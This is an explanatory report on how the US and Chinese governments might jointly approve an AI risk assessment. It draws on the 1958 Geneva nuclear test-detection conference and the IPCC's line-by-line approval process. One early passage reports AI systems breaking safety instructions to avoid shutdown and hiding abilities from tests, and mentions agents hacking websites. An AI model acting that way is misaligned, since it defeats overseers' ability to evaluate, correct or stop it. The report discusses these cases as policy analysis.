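# Where the United States and China could jointly approve an AI risk assessment: an expert group, the UN panel, the International AI Safety Report or paired academy studies

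## What a jointly approved assessment of AI risk would be

A scientific assessment is a report in which experts judge what the existing evidence on a subject shows and how sure they are of it. They weigh published studies against one another, without running new experiments, and set down where researchers agree, where they disagree and what nobody yet knows. Governments have used such reports for decades, most visibly on climate change, where the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body, produces them. A jointly approved assessment of AI risk would be a report of this kind whose wording the American and Chinese governments had both formally agreed to.

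No jointly approved assessment of AI risk exists as of early December 2026, although expert assessments do. An international group of experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and in July forty scientists and specialists published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Neither group needed any government to approve its wording. Governments could add an approval step to one of these efforts, or Washington and Beijing could set up their own, either a joint group of technical experts or a pair of studies in which each country's academy answers the same questions.

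Testing a model is different from assessing AI risk. A tester gives particular AI systems tasks and records what happens. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, AI agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours, but their success rates fell on tasks of eight hours. An assessor weighs that result with many others and decides how far it generalises. The UN panel treated it as a minimum for current models, because models had improved since. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. That exchange could improve the evidence on both sides without producing a shared judgement of it.

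A leaders' statement records what politicians want or promise. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, that Xi called for joint work to keep AI under human control. These statements express intentions, whereas an assessment would address whether people can in fact keep such systems under control. A treaty obliges states to do things, but a government could approve an assessment without changing any policy.

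Much of the difficulty concerns loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. It differs from misuse, where the system does what a malicious person tells it to do. According to the UN panel, the risk grows as people give more freedom to AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision. The panel also says that the usual safeguard, testing before release, becomes less reliable if a model can recognise a test and hide its abilities or intentions. Researchers have already seen AI systems break safety instructions in the laboratory to avoid shutdown. The panel concluded that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. OpenAI acknowledged this year that its agents had hacked websites. The incident is relevant, but it was not a loss of control in this sense if OpenAI could still switch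 the agents off.

The American and Chinese governments matter most here because most of the computing power is in their countries. According to the UN panel, the United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%. These figures exclude clusters that their owners keep secret. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese ones 35 and everyone else 13. A finding endorsed by every government except these two would therefore have the support of states that host about a tenth of that computing power. The two governments also have jurisdiction over the firms that hold much of the evidence. Rivalry between them is another reason for inaction. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump told CBS News he didn't mind guardrails but did not want to put the country in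 "a deep second position".

### The ladder of government involvement

Governments can take part in an assessment without agreeing to any of it, and news reports tend not to distinguish the two. The IPCC's procedures (2013) clearly separate the steps.

Before writing starts, governments nominate authors, and the scientific bureau in charge of the report selects from their nominees and others. This gives a government some influence over who writes but none over what they conclude. Governments later comment on a draft, and the IPCC gives them at least eight weeks to do so. The authors respond to the comments and may reject them.

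Approval is the strongest form of endorsement and comes near the end. Government delegates must agree line by line to the short summary for policymakers. They then accept the full report, which commits them to less. Acceptance means that they regard the chapters as "a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject matter" but have not debated them line by line. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, divides its reports in the same way. The summary also constrains the full report, because once governments have accepted the chapters, the IPCC (2024) permits substantive changes only where they are needed for consistency with the approved summary.

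Governments may welcome a published report or take note of it, for instance in a resolution or a summit communiqué. Taking note acknowledges that the report exists, and welcoming it adds some goodwill. A government can still dispute every finding, even if it has welcomed the report or its own nominees wrote it.

### Four tests

Routes to a joint assessment can be judged on their legitimacy, their speed, how willing the two governments are to take part, and how much the findings would be watered down.

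An assessment's legitimacy depends on who accepts it and why. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, distinguishes governments' trust from scientific credibility. Governments trust a body that responds to their priorities and represents their circumstances, while scientific credibility depends on rigorous methods and the freedom to publish what governments dislike. A report that Washington and Beijing both trusted might still have little standing with scientists, or with the many states that had no part in it.

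Speed is the number of months from the mandate to the published text. By Oweke's figures, an IPCC cycle takes six to seven years and an IPBES assessment takes three. The UN panel took ten months. The General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations, and its preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). These times should be judged against the pace of AI progress. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that trend held, task length would grow roughly three- to sixfold in ten months and 35- to 500-fold in three years. The upper figure is not a forecast, but a three-year-old assessment would clearly describe a different generation of AI systems.

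Each government's willingness to approve an assessment can be judged by what it has signed, voted for or refused, and that record is mixed. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI. Two months later, Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But a government that rejects regulation could still approve a description of the evidence. The General Assembly created the UN panel without a vote, which shows little more than that no state insisted on one.

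A finding is watered down when it loses strength, precision or content to win a government's approval. For example, "unlikely" becomes "uncertain", a percentage becomes "many", or a sentence disappears. Measuring this requires comparing the experts' last draft with the approved version. The IPCC makes the comparison possible by publishing its drafts, the comments and the authors' responses once it has accepted a report. If two governments negotiated in private and released only the result, outsiders could not tell how much had been lost. Some edits improve a text, so counting every change would overstate the damage.

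### Why approval tends to weaken a sentence

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) describes how IPCC member governments approve each summary by consensus. Under that rule any delegation can hold up any sentence, so every approver has to accept each sentence that is approved. Suppose each approver has a strongest wording that it will tolerate, and would also accept anything milder. The approved sentence can then be no stronger than the least willing approver will tolerate, even if all the others would accept something stronger.

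In an invented example, a group of scientists wants to report on the control of AI agents. There are five possible wordings, each stronger than the last, and the scientists and two governments must all agree on one.

| Step | Wording | Scientists | Government A | Government B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers are studying how to control AI agents. | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | Controlling AI agents may become harder in future. | no | yes | yes |
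| 3 | Present methods may fail to keep highly autonomous agents under control. | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | Present methods do not reliably keep highly autonomous agents under control. | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | No reliable method exists, and a failure could be catastrophic. | no | no | no |

The scientists think the evidence supports step 4, so they draft that. They would also sign step 3, which is true but incomplete. They reject step 2 as misleading and step 5 as going beyond the evidence. Step 3 is the only wording that the scientists and both governments accept, so "do not reliably keep" becomes "may fail to keep". If Government A came to accept step 5, nothing would change. If Government B would go no further than step 2, the three would have no common wording, and either the sentence would be dropped or the talks would stall. But if the scientists had no right to refuse, the text would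 move down to step 2 instead. The authors' power to block a wording therefore matters about as much as the governments'.

A whole document can come out weaker than this suggests, because the more reluctant government may change from one sentence to the next. Suppose Government A would accept step 4 on one finding but only step 2 on another, and Government B has the opposite limits. Each government alone would have let one strong sentence through, but together they approve two weak ones. The UN panel's report contains passages that might divide the two governments in this way. One describes a study across 37 countries in which language models rated states with tighter media control more favourably. Another says that coordinated international action on shared standards could prevent a race to the bottom. Beijing would probably resist the first and Washington the second, though this is a guess,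 and neither government has had to vote on either.

The model's weakness is that it treats the ceilings as fixed. Delegates may change their positions when authors show them the underlying studies, or the two sides may trade, each accepting a sentence it dislikes. The overlap is better seen as the starting point for a negotiation whose outcome depends on the people and the rules.

### What a signature adds

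A sentence's usefulness depends on who has approved it as well as on how strongly it is worded. The UN panel's report carries a disclaimer that nothing in it represents the official position of any government, so Washington or Beijing can set aside any line without contradicting itself. A government that has approved a finding can still ignore it, but denying it would mean contradicting itself, which is awkward, particularly when the other side's negotiators have the text in front of them. Approved sentences are also used outside the report. Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, describes how the IPCC's approved messages pass into ministers' speeches and climate negotiations.

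A government's signature is most informative when the statement it signs runs against its interests. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that present methods may fail to control advanced agents. A campaign group publishes that claim, which it would have done 90% of the time if the claim were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The reader should move from 50% to 60%. Now suppose that a government with strong commercial reasons to deny the claim signs it instead, which it would have done 30% of the time if the claim were true and 3% of the time if it were false. The reader should move from 50% to about 91%. The numbers are made up, but they illustrate why a signature is informative to the extent that the government would have withheld it if the evidence had been poor.

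The same reasoning limits the argument, because a government concedes little by signing a warning about its rival's companies, and anyone would sign step 1 in the table whatever the evidence showed. So a signed step 3 may well be more useful in a negotiation than an unsigned step 5, but a signed step 1 is almost useless.

Limiting approval to Washington and Beijing would not necessarily produce a stronger text. If ceilings fell at random across the five steps, the lowest of two would average 2.2 and the lowest of ten about 1.1, so each extra approver would tend to weaken the text. But dropping an approver strengthens a sentence only if that approver was holding it back, and on AI these two governments have the most to lose from an unwelcome finding. When 195 countries approved the summary of the IPCC's latest synthesis report, the United States, China and Saudi Arabia were among those that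 succeeded in weakening its message, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, which drew on the account of the one media outlet allowed to observe. Leaving approval to the United States and China would have kept two of those three and removed the delegations that argue back. A government also probably faces more pressure when it objects alone among 195 than when it objects in a room of two.

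## The 1958 Geneva conference on nuclear test detection: experts from rival states agree one report

The closest precedent for a technical report agreed between rival governments is the Conference of Experts, held in Geneva in 1958. Scientists from eight countries, four on each side of the Cold War, met on 1 July to decide whether it was possible to monitor a ban on nuclear weapons tests. By 21 August they had all accepted one report. Sixteen months later a second group, including several of the same people, failed to agree on how many earthquakes a year could be mistaken for a small nuclear explosion.

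### Who sent the experts

The United States wanted a working system of controls before it would stop testing, and the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. In April 1958 President Eisenhower suggested that technical experts study the controls. According to *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, thought it extremely unlikely that Moscow would accept. The State Department sent the decisive letter without consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had objected that experts could contribute nothing until governments agreed, but he accepted on 9 May.

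The Soviet government maintained that an agreed report would oblige both sides to stop testing. The US government disagreed, and the conference went ahead without settling the point. The US government was also divided over a test ban, but officials for and against a ban could both support technical talks. A government's willingness to send experts was therefore a poor guide to whether it would accept the consequences of their findings, and the same may be true of any expert group that comes out of the current US-China dialogue.

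The Western countries sent a single panel of seven. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* shows that American officials expected to supply its chairman and to choose the other countries' members, who would serve as individual experts and not for their governments. The chairman was James Fisk, a physicist and vice-president of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Officials balanced the views of the three Americans. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes Ernest Lawrence as an opponent of a ban, Robert Bacher as a moderate supporter and Fisk as neutral. The head of the Atomic Energy Commission had wanted Edward Teller, a much fiercer opponent, but met so much resistance that he proposed Lawrence instead.

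The Soviet Union did nearly all the talking for the Eastern side. Its team, led by the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, included a Nobel laureate and a senior diplomat, Semen Tsarapkin. Tsarapkin never spoke in a formal session, but the others present could easily see that he had a crucial say in the Eastern position. The Americans brought three fairly junior diplomats as advisers, and Dulles told his scientists to treat the work as "a purely scientific technical job".

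### A narrow question

The experts had to say which methods could detect a secret nuclear explosion and what network of stations those methods would need. The Soviet delegation spent the first two days trying to add a commitment to stop testing. Scoville, one of the American advisers, writes in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that the Soviets then asked for a day's delay, obviously to get instructions, and dropped the demand.

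The scientists then assessed each detection method in turn. An explosion in the air sends out a pressure wave, and with enough listening posts they expected to locate a one-kiloton blast (equal to 1,000 tons of TNT) up to at least 30 kilometres high. Instruments in the ocean could pick up even small explosions 10,000 kilometres away. Ground posts could collect fallout from a one-kiloton explosion in the lower atmosphere within 5 to 20 days, and aircraft could collect fresher samples. Explosions above ground also give off a pulse of radio waves, but beyond about 1,000 kilometres the pulse is hard to tell from lightning. Neither side had measurements to offer on explosions at very high altitude, so the experts made no recommendation for detecting them.

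Evidence sometimes changed the other side's position. The Soviet scientists had calculated from theory how far away a listening post could detect a pressure wave. Overnight, three Western scientists analysed more than 200 observations of real tests and found that the ranges were much shorter. The Soviets then accepted the Western draft with minor changes. Agreeing on sampling flights was harder, because they looked to Moscow like spying. After several weeks, the two sides agreed that each country's own planes would collect samples over its territory, with foreign observers on board. This was the only wording the Western scientists referred to Washington for approval.

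Underground tests were the hardest to identify because only their seismic waves could be detected. Detecting a tremor is fairly easy, but telling whether a bomb or an earthquake caused it is not. An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, whereas an earthquake usually pushes it outward in some directions and pulls it inward in others, so analysts need a clear record of the first movement from several stations around the event. In July 1958 the scientists had seismic records of only one deep underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier.

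### The agreed network

Each proposal for a network implied a different answer to how small a secret explosion the system had to catch.

| Proposal | Control posts | What it could do about underground tests |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100–110 | By a Western estimate, identify 5% of one-kiloton explosions, 50% at 5 kilotons and 90% at 20 |
| First Western | about 650 | Identify 90% of one-kiloton explosions |
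| Agreed | 160–170 on land, about 10 on ships | Recognise as natural about 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, but few as strong as a one-kiloton one |

In practice, the agreed system had a threshold of about five kilotons underground and one kiloton elsewhere below high altitude. The experts expected it to leave 20 to 100 events a year of five kilotons or more that only on-site inspectors could explain.

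Fisk had proposed a report that listed all three networks with the strengths and limits of each. Fedorov would consider only a report with one network, which was a much greater commitment. Fisk also asked Washington whether the middle network was an acceptable risk, but got no assurance. The scientists had to decide what size of secret test their countries could tolerate, which was not a scientific question. They settled on the middle network on 11 August.

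The experts did water down their report in some ways. They reduced the three options to one, mentioned ways of concealing a test only in passing, and reached seismic conclusions considerably more optimistic than the Americans' first presentation, although still consistent with the Rainier test. But cutting the network from 650 posts to about 170 did not in itself water down the report, because the experts stated what the smaller network would miss.

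Less than four months passed between Khrushchev's acceptance and the published report, compared with ten for the UN's AI panel. The scientists worked this fast largely because their question was narrow, which let them put off nearly everything their governments disagreed about.

### New data and a fixed text

New evidence undermined the agreement after about four months. In the autumn of 1958 the United States set off a series of underground explosions in Nevada (Barth counts seven, Jacobson and Stein eight), and American seismologists concluded that small explosions were considerably harder to identify than the experts had thought.

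At Geneva the scientists had put Rainier's seismic magnitude at 4.25. The formula that the Americans fitted to the new data, *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*, where *M* is the magnitude and *Y* the explosive yield in kilotons, gives about 3.9 for Rainier's 1.7 kilotons. As a rule of thumb, earthquakes become ten times as common with each drop of one magnitude. Lowering the estimate by a little over a third of a magnitude therefore more than doubles the number of earthquakes that could be mistaken for an explosion of the same yield. In 1958 the experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion, and the Americans now raised that estimate to 25,000.

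The day after the conference closed, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty based on the experts' report, although neither government had approved it sentence by sentence. For the next three years, its total of 170 to 180 posts was the fixed starting point of the talks. On 5 January 1959 American diplomats presented the new data in raw form. They had no proposal for changing the network, partly because some in the State Department doubted that the agencies in Washington could agree on a reasonable one. Two days later they asked for a technical working group. Tsarapkin, by now the chief Soviet negotiator, refused, arguing that new information could always turn up and that political negotiations needed a fixed basis.

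He had a point. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, Fisk himself calls the new data more reliable than the Rainier data but still very uncertain, and warns that further tests might change the figures again. A text that either side could reopen after every new result would be a poor basis for a treaty.

Still, the U.S. State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* describes two technical fixes: about 100 seismometers at each post instead of 10, and a grid of unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions. The panel thought the grid would greatly improve the identification of one-kiloton events. But Moscow refused until November to discuss the figures that these fixes were meant to improve, a delay far longer than the Geneva experts had taken to write their report. Meanwhile, the treaty conference,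 which had adopted four articles in its first 28 meetings, adopted none in the next 43. A separate dispute over who would run the control system also contributed.

In March 1959 the negotiators agreed on an article that called for a review of the system two years after the treaty came into force. The treaty never came into force, so the article was never used.

### Experts as delegates

The second group, Technical Working Group 2, met in Geneva in November and December 1959. Fisk and Fedorov again led the two sides. The Americans wanted to revise the estimates of what the network could detect, while the Soviets wanted to defend the 1958 conclusions because a test ban depended on them.

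The Soviet scientists recalculated some of the magnitudes and left out some measurements, including those from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, which they considered unreliable. Their formula was *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*. The two formulas agree for an explosion of about 45 kilotons and diverge as the yield falls, so the two sides disagreed most about the small explosions that a cheating state would choose. At one kiloton the formulas differ by just over half a magnitude, which by the same rule of thumb cuts the number of comparable earthquakes by a factor of about 3.5. The Soviets first counted 7,400 a year, close to what that factor implies, and 3,000 in their final report.

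The Soviets used the text of the 1958 report to argue for ignoring measurements. They objected that the Americans' seismograph did not match the instrument the report specified, and Fisk replied that no existing instrument did, including the Soviet ones. Fedorov conceded that the Bible was open to many interpretations but insisted that the report was not.

Hans Bethe, a prominent American supporter of a test ban, gave a paper at the 1958 conference arguing that nobody could muffle the seismic signal of an underground explosion. In 1959 he defended a new theory that setting off a bomb in a very large cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. Because the theory made a ban harder to police, his support for the theory counts for more than that of Albert Latter, a declared opponent of a ban who presented it with him. A government's signature on an unwelcome finding counts for more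 for the same reason. Bethe had changed his mind within sixteen months, but the wording of the conference report gave the diplomats no way to change theirs.

Barth finds that by the end every scientist's position matched his nationality. He finds nothing in the records to suggest that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that the Americans had orders to stress disagreement. The data allowed more than one interpretation, and each side interpreted them in the way that suited its government's case, perhaps without being told to.

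American officials left the conference doubting that scientists could be apolitical in such a political setting. When new seismic results came in during 1962, they declined to propose another joint group and instead sent American scientists to brief the other delegations informally. Soviet diplomats, for their part, had had to retract positions that their scientists took in a later advisory group.

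### What the report achieved

A more generous reading is that the 1958 report opened the way to treaty talks. Scoville counts three major Soviet concessions in the report: sampling flights, 15 to 20 control posts on Soviet soil, and the principle of inspection. The negotiations that followed ran from 31 October 1958 to January 1962, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The period of the conference on the discontinuance of Nuclear Weapon tests* (1970). The United States and the Soviet Union largely refrained from nuclear tests for nearly three of those years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. In 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

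The report deserves credit for the talks and probably for the pause, but much less for the treaty, which left out underground tests and needed no international control posts. Jacobson and Stein attribute the American shift towards such a treaty to other causes, including the outcry over fallout and declining military interest in further tests. Better seismology also played a part. By 1962 American scientists had cut their estimate of shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4 in the Soviet Union from about 600 a year to 170, and they thought detection would be somewhat easier than most of them had supposed in 1958. American estimates had thus become more pessimistic in 1959 and more optimistic again by 1962, and a report treated as binding could not have reflected either change.

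The report also had narrower legitimacy than its eight nationalities suggest. A French physicist sat on the Western panel, but on the second day of the conference Charles de Gaulle, the French premier, wrote to Khrushchev that France would not accept a test ban without other disarmament. France later built and tested its own bomb.

### Where AI is different

Seismologists narrowed their disagreement within four years by recording more explosions and earthquakes. No comparable measurement would settle whether people will lose control of AI systems more capable than today's. Experts can test present systems, but how far the results apply to later ones is a matter of judgement, and researchers disagree about it even within the same country. An expert group could still take a question as narrow as Geneva's, such as whether a particular test can detect when a model is hiding an ability. It might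 then finish as quickly as the Geneva experts did, but its answer would cover only a small part of the risk.

Another difference is who holds the evidence. In 1958 the governments owned the bombs and the test sites, yet neither delegation would reveal how well its national detection system worked. AI companies hold their own internal test results and incident records, so American and Chinese experts could weigh these only if the firms handed them over or their governments made them do so. Firms have commercial as well as national reasons for secrecy.

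An AI report might be easier to correct than the 1958 one if no treaty depended on it. Moscow defended the 1958 figures so stubbornly because diplomats were building a treaty on them, and without a treaty governments would have less reason to do that. But they would have to revise the report often, because AI systems change quickly. The best time to agree a date for the second edition would be before the first comes out, when neither side has figures to defend.

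## The climate panel's summaries: what happens when governments approve each line

At Geneva the same few people weighed the evidence and represented their governments. The IPCC separates the two jobs, but some of the scientists attend when government delegates approve each summary. The panel has worked roughly this way since 1990, so researchers can compare many drafts with the texts governments approved.

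In each of the IPCC's assessment cycles, one group of scientists assesses the physics of climate change, another assesses its impacts, and a third assesses ways to cut emissions. Each group writes a report of more than 1,000 pages, with a summary of about 30. A shorter synthesis report combines the three, and governments approve the summaries of all four reports.

### From the outline to the final night

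Governments first influence a report through its outline, where they can exclude a question rather than weaken the answer later. Under the IPCC's rules, a meeting of experts drafts the outline, and the member governments then decide the scope, schedule and budget. Hughes describes a dispute at this stage over the assessment completed in 2014. Many developed countries wanted the authors to examine the usual division of the world into developed and developing countries, and the larger emitters resisted any chapter heading that would encourage this.

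Governments also argue over timetables. In the current cycle, which began in 2023, experts met in Kuala Lumpur in December 2024 to propose outlines. According to SCNAT's *62nd Plenary Meeting of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, governments were still discussing both the outlines and the schedule in Hangzhou in February 2025. The IPCC says that in October 2025 they agreed a 2026 workplan for the three main reports.

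The next step is to nominate and choose authors. *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) counts 2,858 nominees for the sixth assessment, which ran from 2015 to 2023, of whom the bureau chose 721. A smaller team, usually two people from each chapter, drafts the summary. Hughes calculates that 14 countries supplied 60% of these drafters in the last two assessments, and that the United States alone supplied 14%.

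Outside experts comment on a first draft of the chapters, then both experts and governments comment on a second. Governments get one more round of written comments on the summary alone. The authors have roughly two weeks to redraft it, and delegates often receive the result only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens. The chairs time this carefully because delegates who get the text early arrive with firmer objections, while those who get it late may spend the first morning complaining.

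An approval session held in person lasts about five days. Staff project the summary onto a screen, and delegations raise their flags to comment on each passage. The introduction is only three or four sentences long, but it can take hours because almost every delegation has an opinion on it. When delegates cannot agree, the chairs send the governments concerned out of the hall to work on the wording with the authors. Most sessions end with an all-night sitting. In the sixth assessment, when the pandemic forced the three groups to meet online, each session had two weeks.

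Approval takes up little of the IPCC's six- or seven-year cycle. Governments usually get at least eight weeks for their last written comments. With that minimum, the comment round, the redraft and the approval session take about eleven weeks in total. The UN's AI panel, which chose not to copy this procedure, spent ten months on its first report. Another eleven weeks would have added about a quarter to that time.

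Governments share the work unevenly. On average, 111 have attended the sessions that approve a synthesis report, but most countries send a single delegate, who cannot attend the main session and a side meeting at once. Hughes puts the number of core participants at about 30. In the published summaries of the sixth assessment's three main sessions, the EU and its members account for 24% of recorded interventions, India for 15%, Saudi Arabia for 11% and the United States for 9%. China is not among these four, although it sends one of the larger delegations. These counts measure how often governments spoke, but one well-placed objection can matter more than many suggestions.

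A summary must be consistent with the chapters of the underlying report, and the authors judge whether a proposed wording is, so a delegate cannot insert a claim that the chapters contradict. Deletions are harder to resist, because a summary can leave out a finding without contradicting anything. The scientists in the earlier invented example could refuse a misleading sentence, but they would have had no such grounds to object to leaving a finding out. A finding that delegates cut from the summary should still remain in the chapter.

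### Measuring the changes

Mach and colleagues compared the drafts of eight summaries from the 2007 and 2013–14 assessments, as sent to governments for written comment, with the approved texts. All eight summaries got longer, by between 17% and 53%. For the 2014 summary on impacts, they also traced each change and recorded up to two reasons for it. Of the 886 changes they counted, the summary's writers made 598 before the approval session, in response to written comments, and the other 288 came during the session.

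Before the session, the authors mostly worked on clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. During it, changes more often added examples or made the text more relevant to policy. Any softening would probably appear as changes to emphasis, balance or degree of qualification, which the researchers counted as about 16% of the recorded reasons for changes before the session and 23% during it. Delegates therefore pressed harder on the strength of claims during the session, but most of their changes were made for other reasons.

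The researchers had inside knowledge of the process they were judging. One of them, Chris Field, had co-chaired the impacts group, and Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* quotes him calling the approval process "a little jewel". This knowledge helped them identify the reasons for each change, but outsiders might have coded some of those reasons less favorably. Word counts are also a poor measure of strength, because adding a caveat makes a text longer too.

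The word counts are more useful when broken down by passage. Mach and colleagues examined nine passages from the 2013–14 summaries that participants had singled out as politically sensitive.

| Passage | Summary | Words in draft | Words approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rise in temperature | Physical science | 132 | 217 |
| Variation in warming from decade to decade | Physical science | 54 | 128 |
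| Cumulative emissions | Physical science | 145 | 275 |
| Global economic impacts | Impacts | 113 | 259 |
| Fundamental changes in response to climate change | Impacts | 163 | 153 |
| Box on the climate convention's objective | Impacts | 445 | 593 |
| Approaches to mitigation, including ethics | Mitigation | 911 | 1,027 |
| International cooperation on mitigation | Mitigation | 677 | 233 |
| Box on the climate convention's objective | Synthesis | 156 | 0 |

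Sensitive passages usually grew because delegates asked for explanations and qualifications until everyone could accept the text. Where they could not agree, they shortened or removed it. In most of the eight summaries, the revisers deleted between 7 and 17 words for every 100 they added. In the 2014 mitigation summary they deleted 33, and in the 2007 summary on impacts 47. Both sessions were unusually tense, and the 2007 session ran into an extra day. Mach and colleagues suggest that the tension may have caused the deletions, but also that the drafters may have rewritten so much beforehand that delegates arrived annoyed.

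Crippa and Bayer studied a later text, the 2022 summary on mitigation. Governments sent 4,954 written comments on the draft, and research assistants checked whether the summary's authors had changed the passage in response. The authors took up 31% of the comments, and 8% led to a deletion. They deleted the word "potential" from one paragraph at India's request. They did not act on Argentina's request to replace "plant-based diets" with "low carbon options", or on Saudi Arabia's objection that a sentence projecting 2.4°C to 3.5°C of warming under current policies was policy prescriptive.

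Governments' comments were more likely to be taken up when the authors in charge of a passage worked in their own country. After allowing for differences between countries and between passages, Crippa and Bayer estimated that the chance rose from 43% where no academic author came from the commenting country to 63% where about a third did. They think academics favour their home governments to help their careers, but the evidence for that motive is weak. When they showed 167 past authors invented comments with a government's name attached, the authors did not favour their own government, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest preference. Authors may simply find comments that draw on research from home easier to understand. Whatever the cause, a panel made up half of Americans and half of Chinese would give both governments this advantage on nearly every page.

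These figures cover only written comments. There is less evidence on the approval sessions of 2021 to 2023, and EcoWatch's account of the 2023 synthesis does not count changes the way Mach and colleagues did.

### Berlin, 2014

Delegates met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve the mitigation summary while governments were negotiating the treaty that became the Paris Agreement. The earlier Kyoto Protocol had set emissions targets only for developed countries, and whether to keep that division was among the most contentious questions in the treaty talks. Any table that sorted countries into groups could therefore start an argument about who should pay.

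The written comments that Hughes reproduces show that the dispute began before anyone reached Berlin. According to one draft sentence, developed countries bear much of the causal responsibility for climate change because of their historical emissions. A reviewer whose position Hughes identifies with the developed countries called this biased and factually incorrect, because developing countries had produced 48% of emissions between 1850 and 2010. The same reviewer proposed a milder version, in which countries' historic emissions "help determine their causal responsibility". This was true, but it left out the distinction between developed and developing countries, so readers could not have learned from it which countries were responsible.

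Other governments objected from the opposite side, with each side trying to remove the comparison that made it look worse. China complained that the draft focused on the years from 2000 to 2010, when its own emissions had risen fast, and neglected longer trends and emissions per person. Another reviewer asked to delete a clause saying that emissions from countries outside the developed group had grown rapidly.

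During approval, the summary lost three figures and ten panels that showed greenhouse gas emissions with countries grouped by region or income. The section on international cooperation shrank by two-thirds, although the summary as a whole ended up 27% longer than the draft. *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations* (Bayer and Crippa, 2025) attributes governments' refusal to be grouped by wealth and past emissions to a fear that categories in an approved text could later be used in negotiations to require them to cut emissions or provide money.

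Participants published their accounts in *Science* that year. One group, Dubash and colleagues, argued against shielding the summaries from politics. According to Mach and colleagues, the group thought that scientists and governments should work more closely on the text, and that authors should anticipate how governments will read a figure.

### Facts that name nobody

The cuts made in Berlin suggest that governments treat two kinds of finding differently. At the IPCC, they have mostly approved findings about how the world works, such as that the planet has warmed or that warming rises with total emissions, though often with added explanation. They have cut findings about which states caused a problem or should solve it.

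The hardest test of this was the carbon budget, the idea that warming is almost proportional to all the carbon dioxide ever emitted, so that any temperature limit implies a fixed total. *Changing climate change*, a study of how the idea passed through the IPCC, describes the session that approved the physical science summary in September 2013. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil were among the countries that opposed the reference to cumulative emissions, and critics of one figure complained that it ignored gases other than carbon dioxide. Delegates reportedly approved the passage last, and it almost doubled in length, by Mach and colleagues' count. The chapter's authors had expected resistance because of review comments and rumours, and had taken care to support their text sentence by sentence.

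Governments approved the carbon budget even though it has large consequences for high-emitting countries, so political sensitivity alone does not explain what they cut. Its opponents may have eventually given way because it sets a total without dividing it among states.

The pattern goes back to the first assessment, in 1990. Delegates approved the summary on physical science at a fairly collegial three-day meeting, but the later session on a combined report came close to collapse. By the end, most of the delegates were shouting at each other on the podium. Hughes recounts that they rescued the report by assembling long extracts from the physical science summary and a few of the less contentious conclusions from the other two summaries.

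A rival explanation is that physical scientists share methods and standards of proof more than contributors to the other reports do, who come from many disciplines. The physical scientists' sentences may survive because they agree on them and can defend them, whether or not the sentences name anyone. Neither explanation fully accounts for the box on the climate convention's objective, which delegates expanded in one 2014 summary and deleted from another. The chairing and mood of a session evidently matter too.

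The figures cut in Berlin reported measured emissions, but the choice of how to group countries made them politically contentious. Developed countries look more responsible when emissions are counted from 1850 rather than from 2000, and populous countries look less responsible when emissions are counted per person. The data cannot settle which count is fairest, so a government that objects to a single comparison may have a reasonable point. The remedy would be to print several comparisons, since removing them all leaves readers with less information than any of the governments had.

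### Whether approval binds governments

Defenders of the procedure say it does more than improve the wording. IPCC (2018) describes approval as a dialogue between a report's writers and its users, and says that governments' endorsement underpins the report's authority. Geden et al. (2025) argue that the discussions are valuable partly because they help participants reach a shared understanding. Field argues that authors learn how their explanations sound to officials while they can still improve them. The growth in explanatory text that Mach and colleagues measured is consistent with Field's argument.

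It is harder to show that approval changes what governments do. The reports do not legally bind the states that approve them, according to a writer on the University of Eastern Finland's site who has covered sessions for the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. At the UN climate talks in December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to welcome the report on 1.5°C of warming that governments had approved two months earlier.

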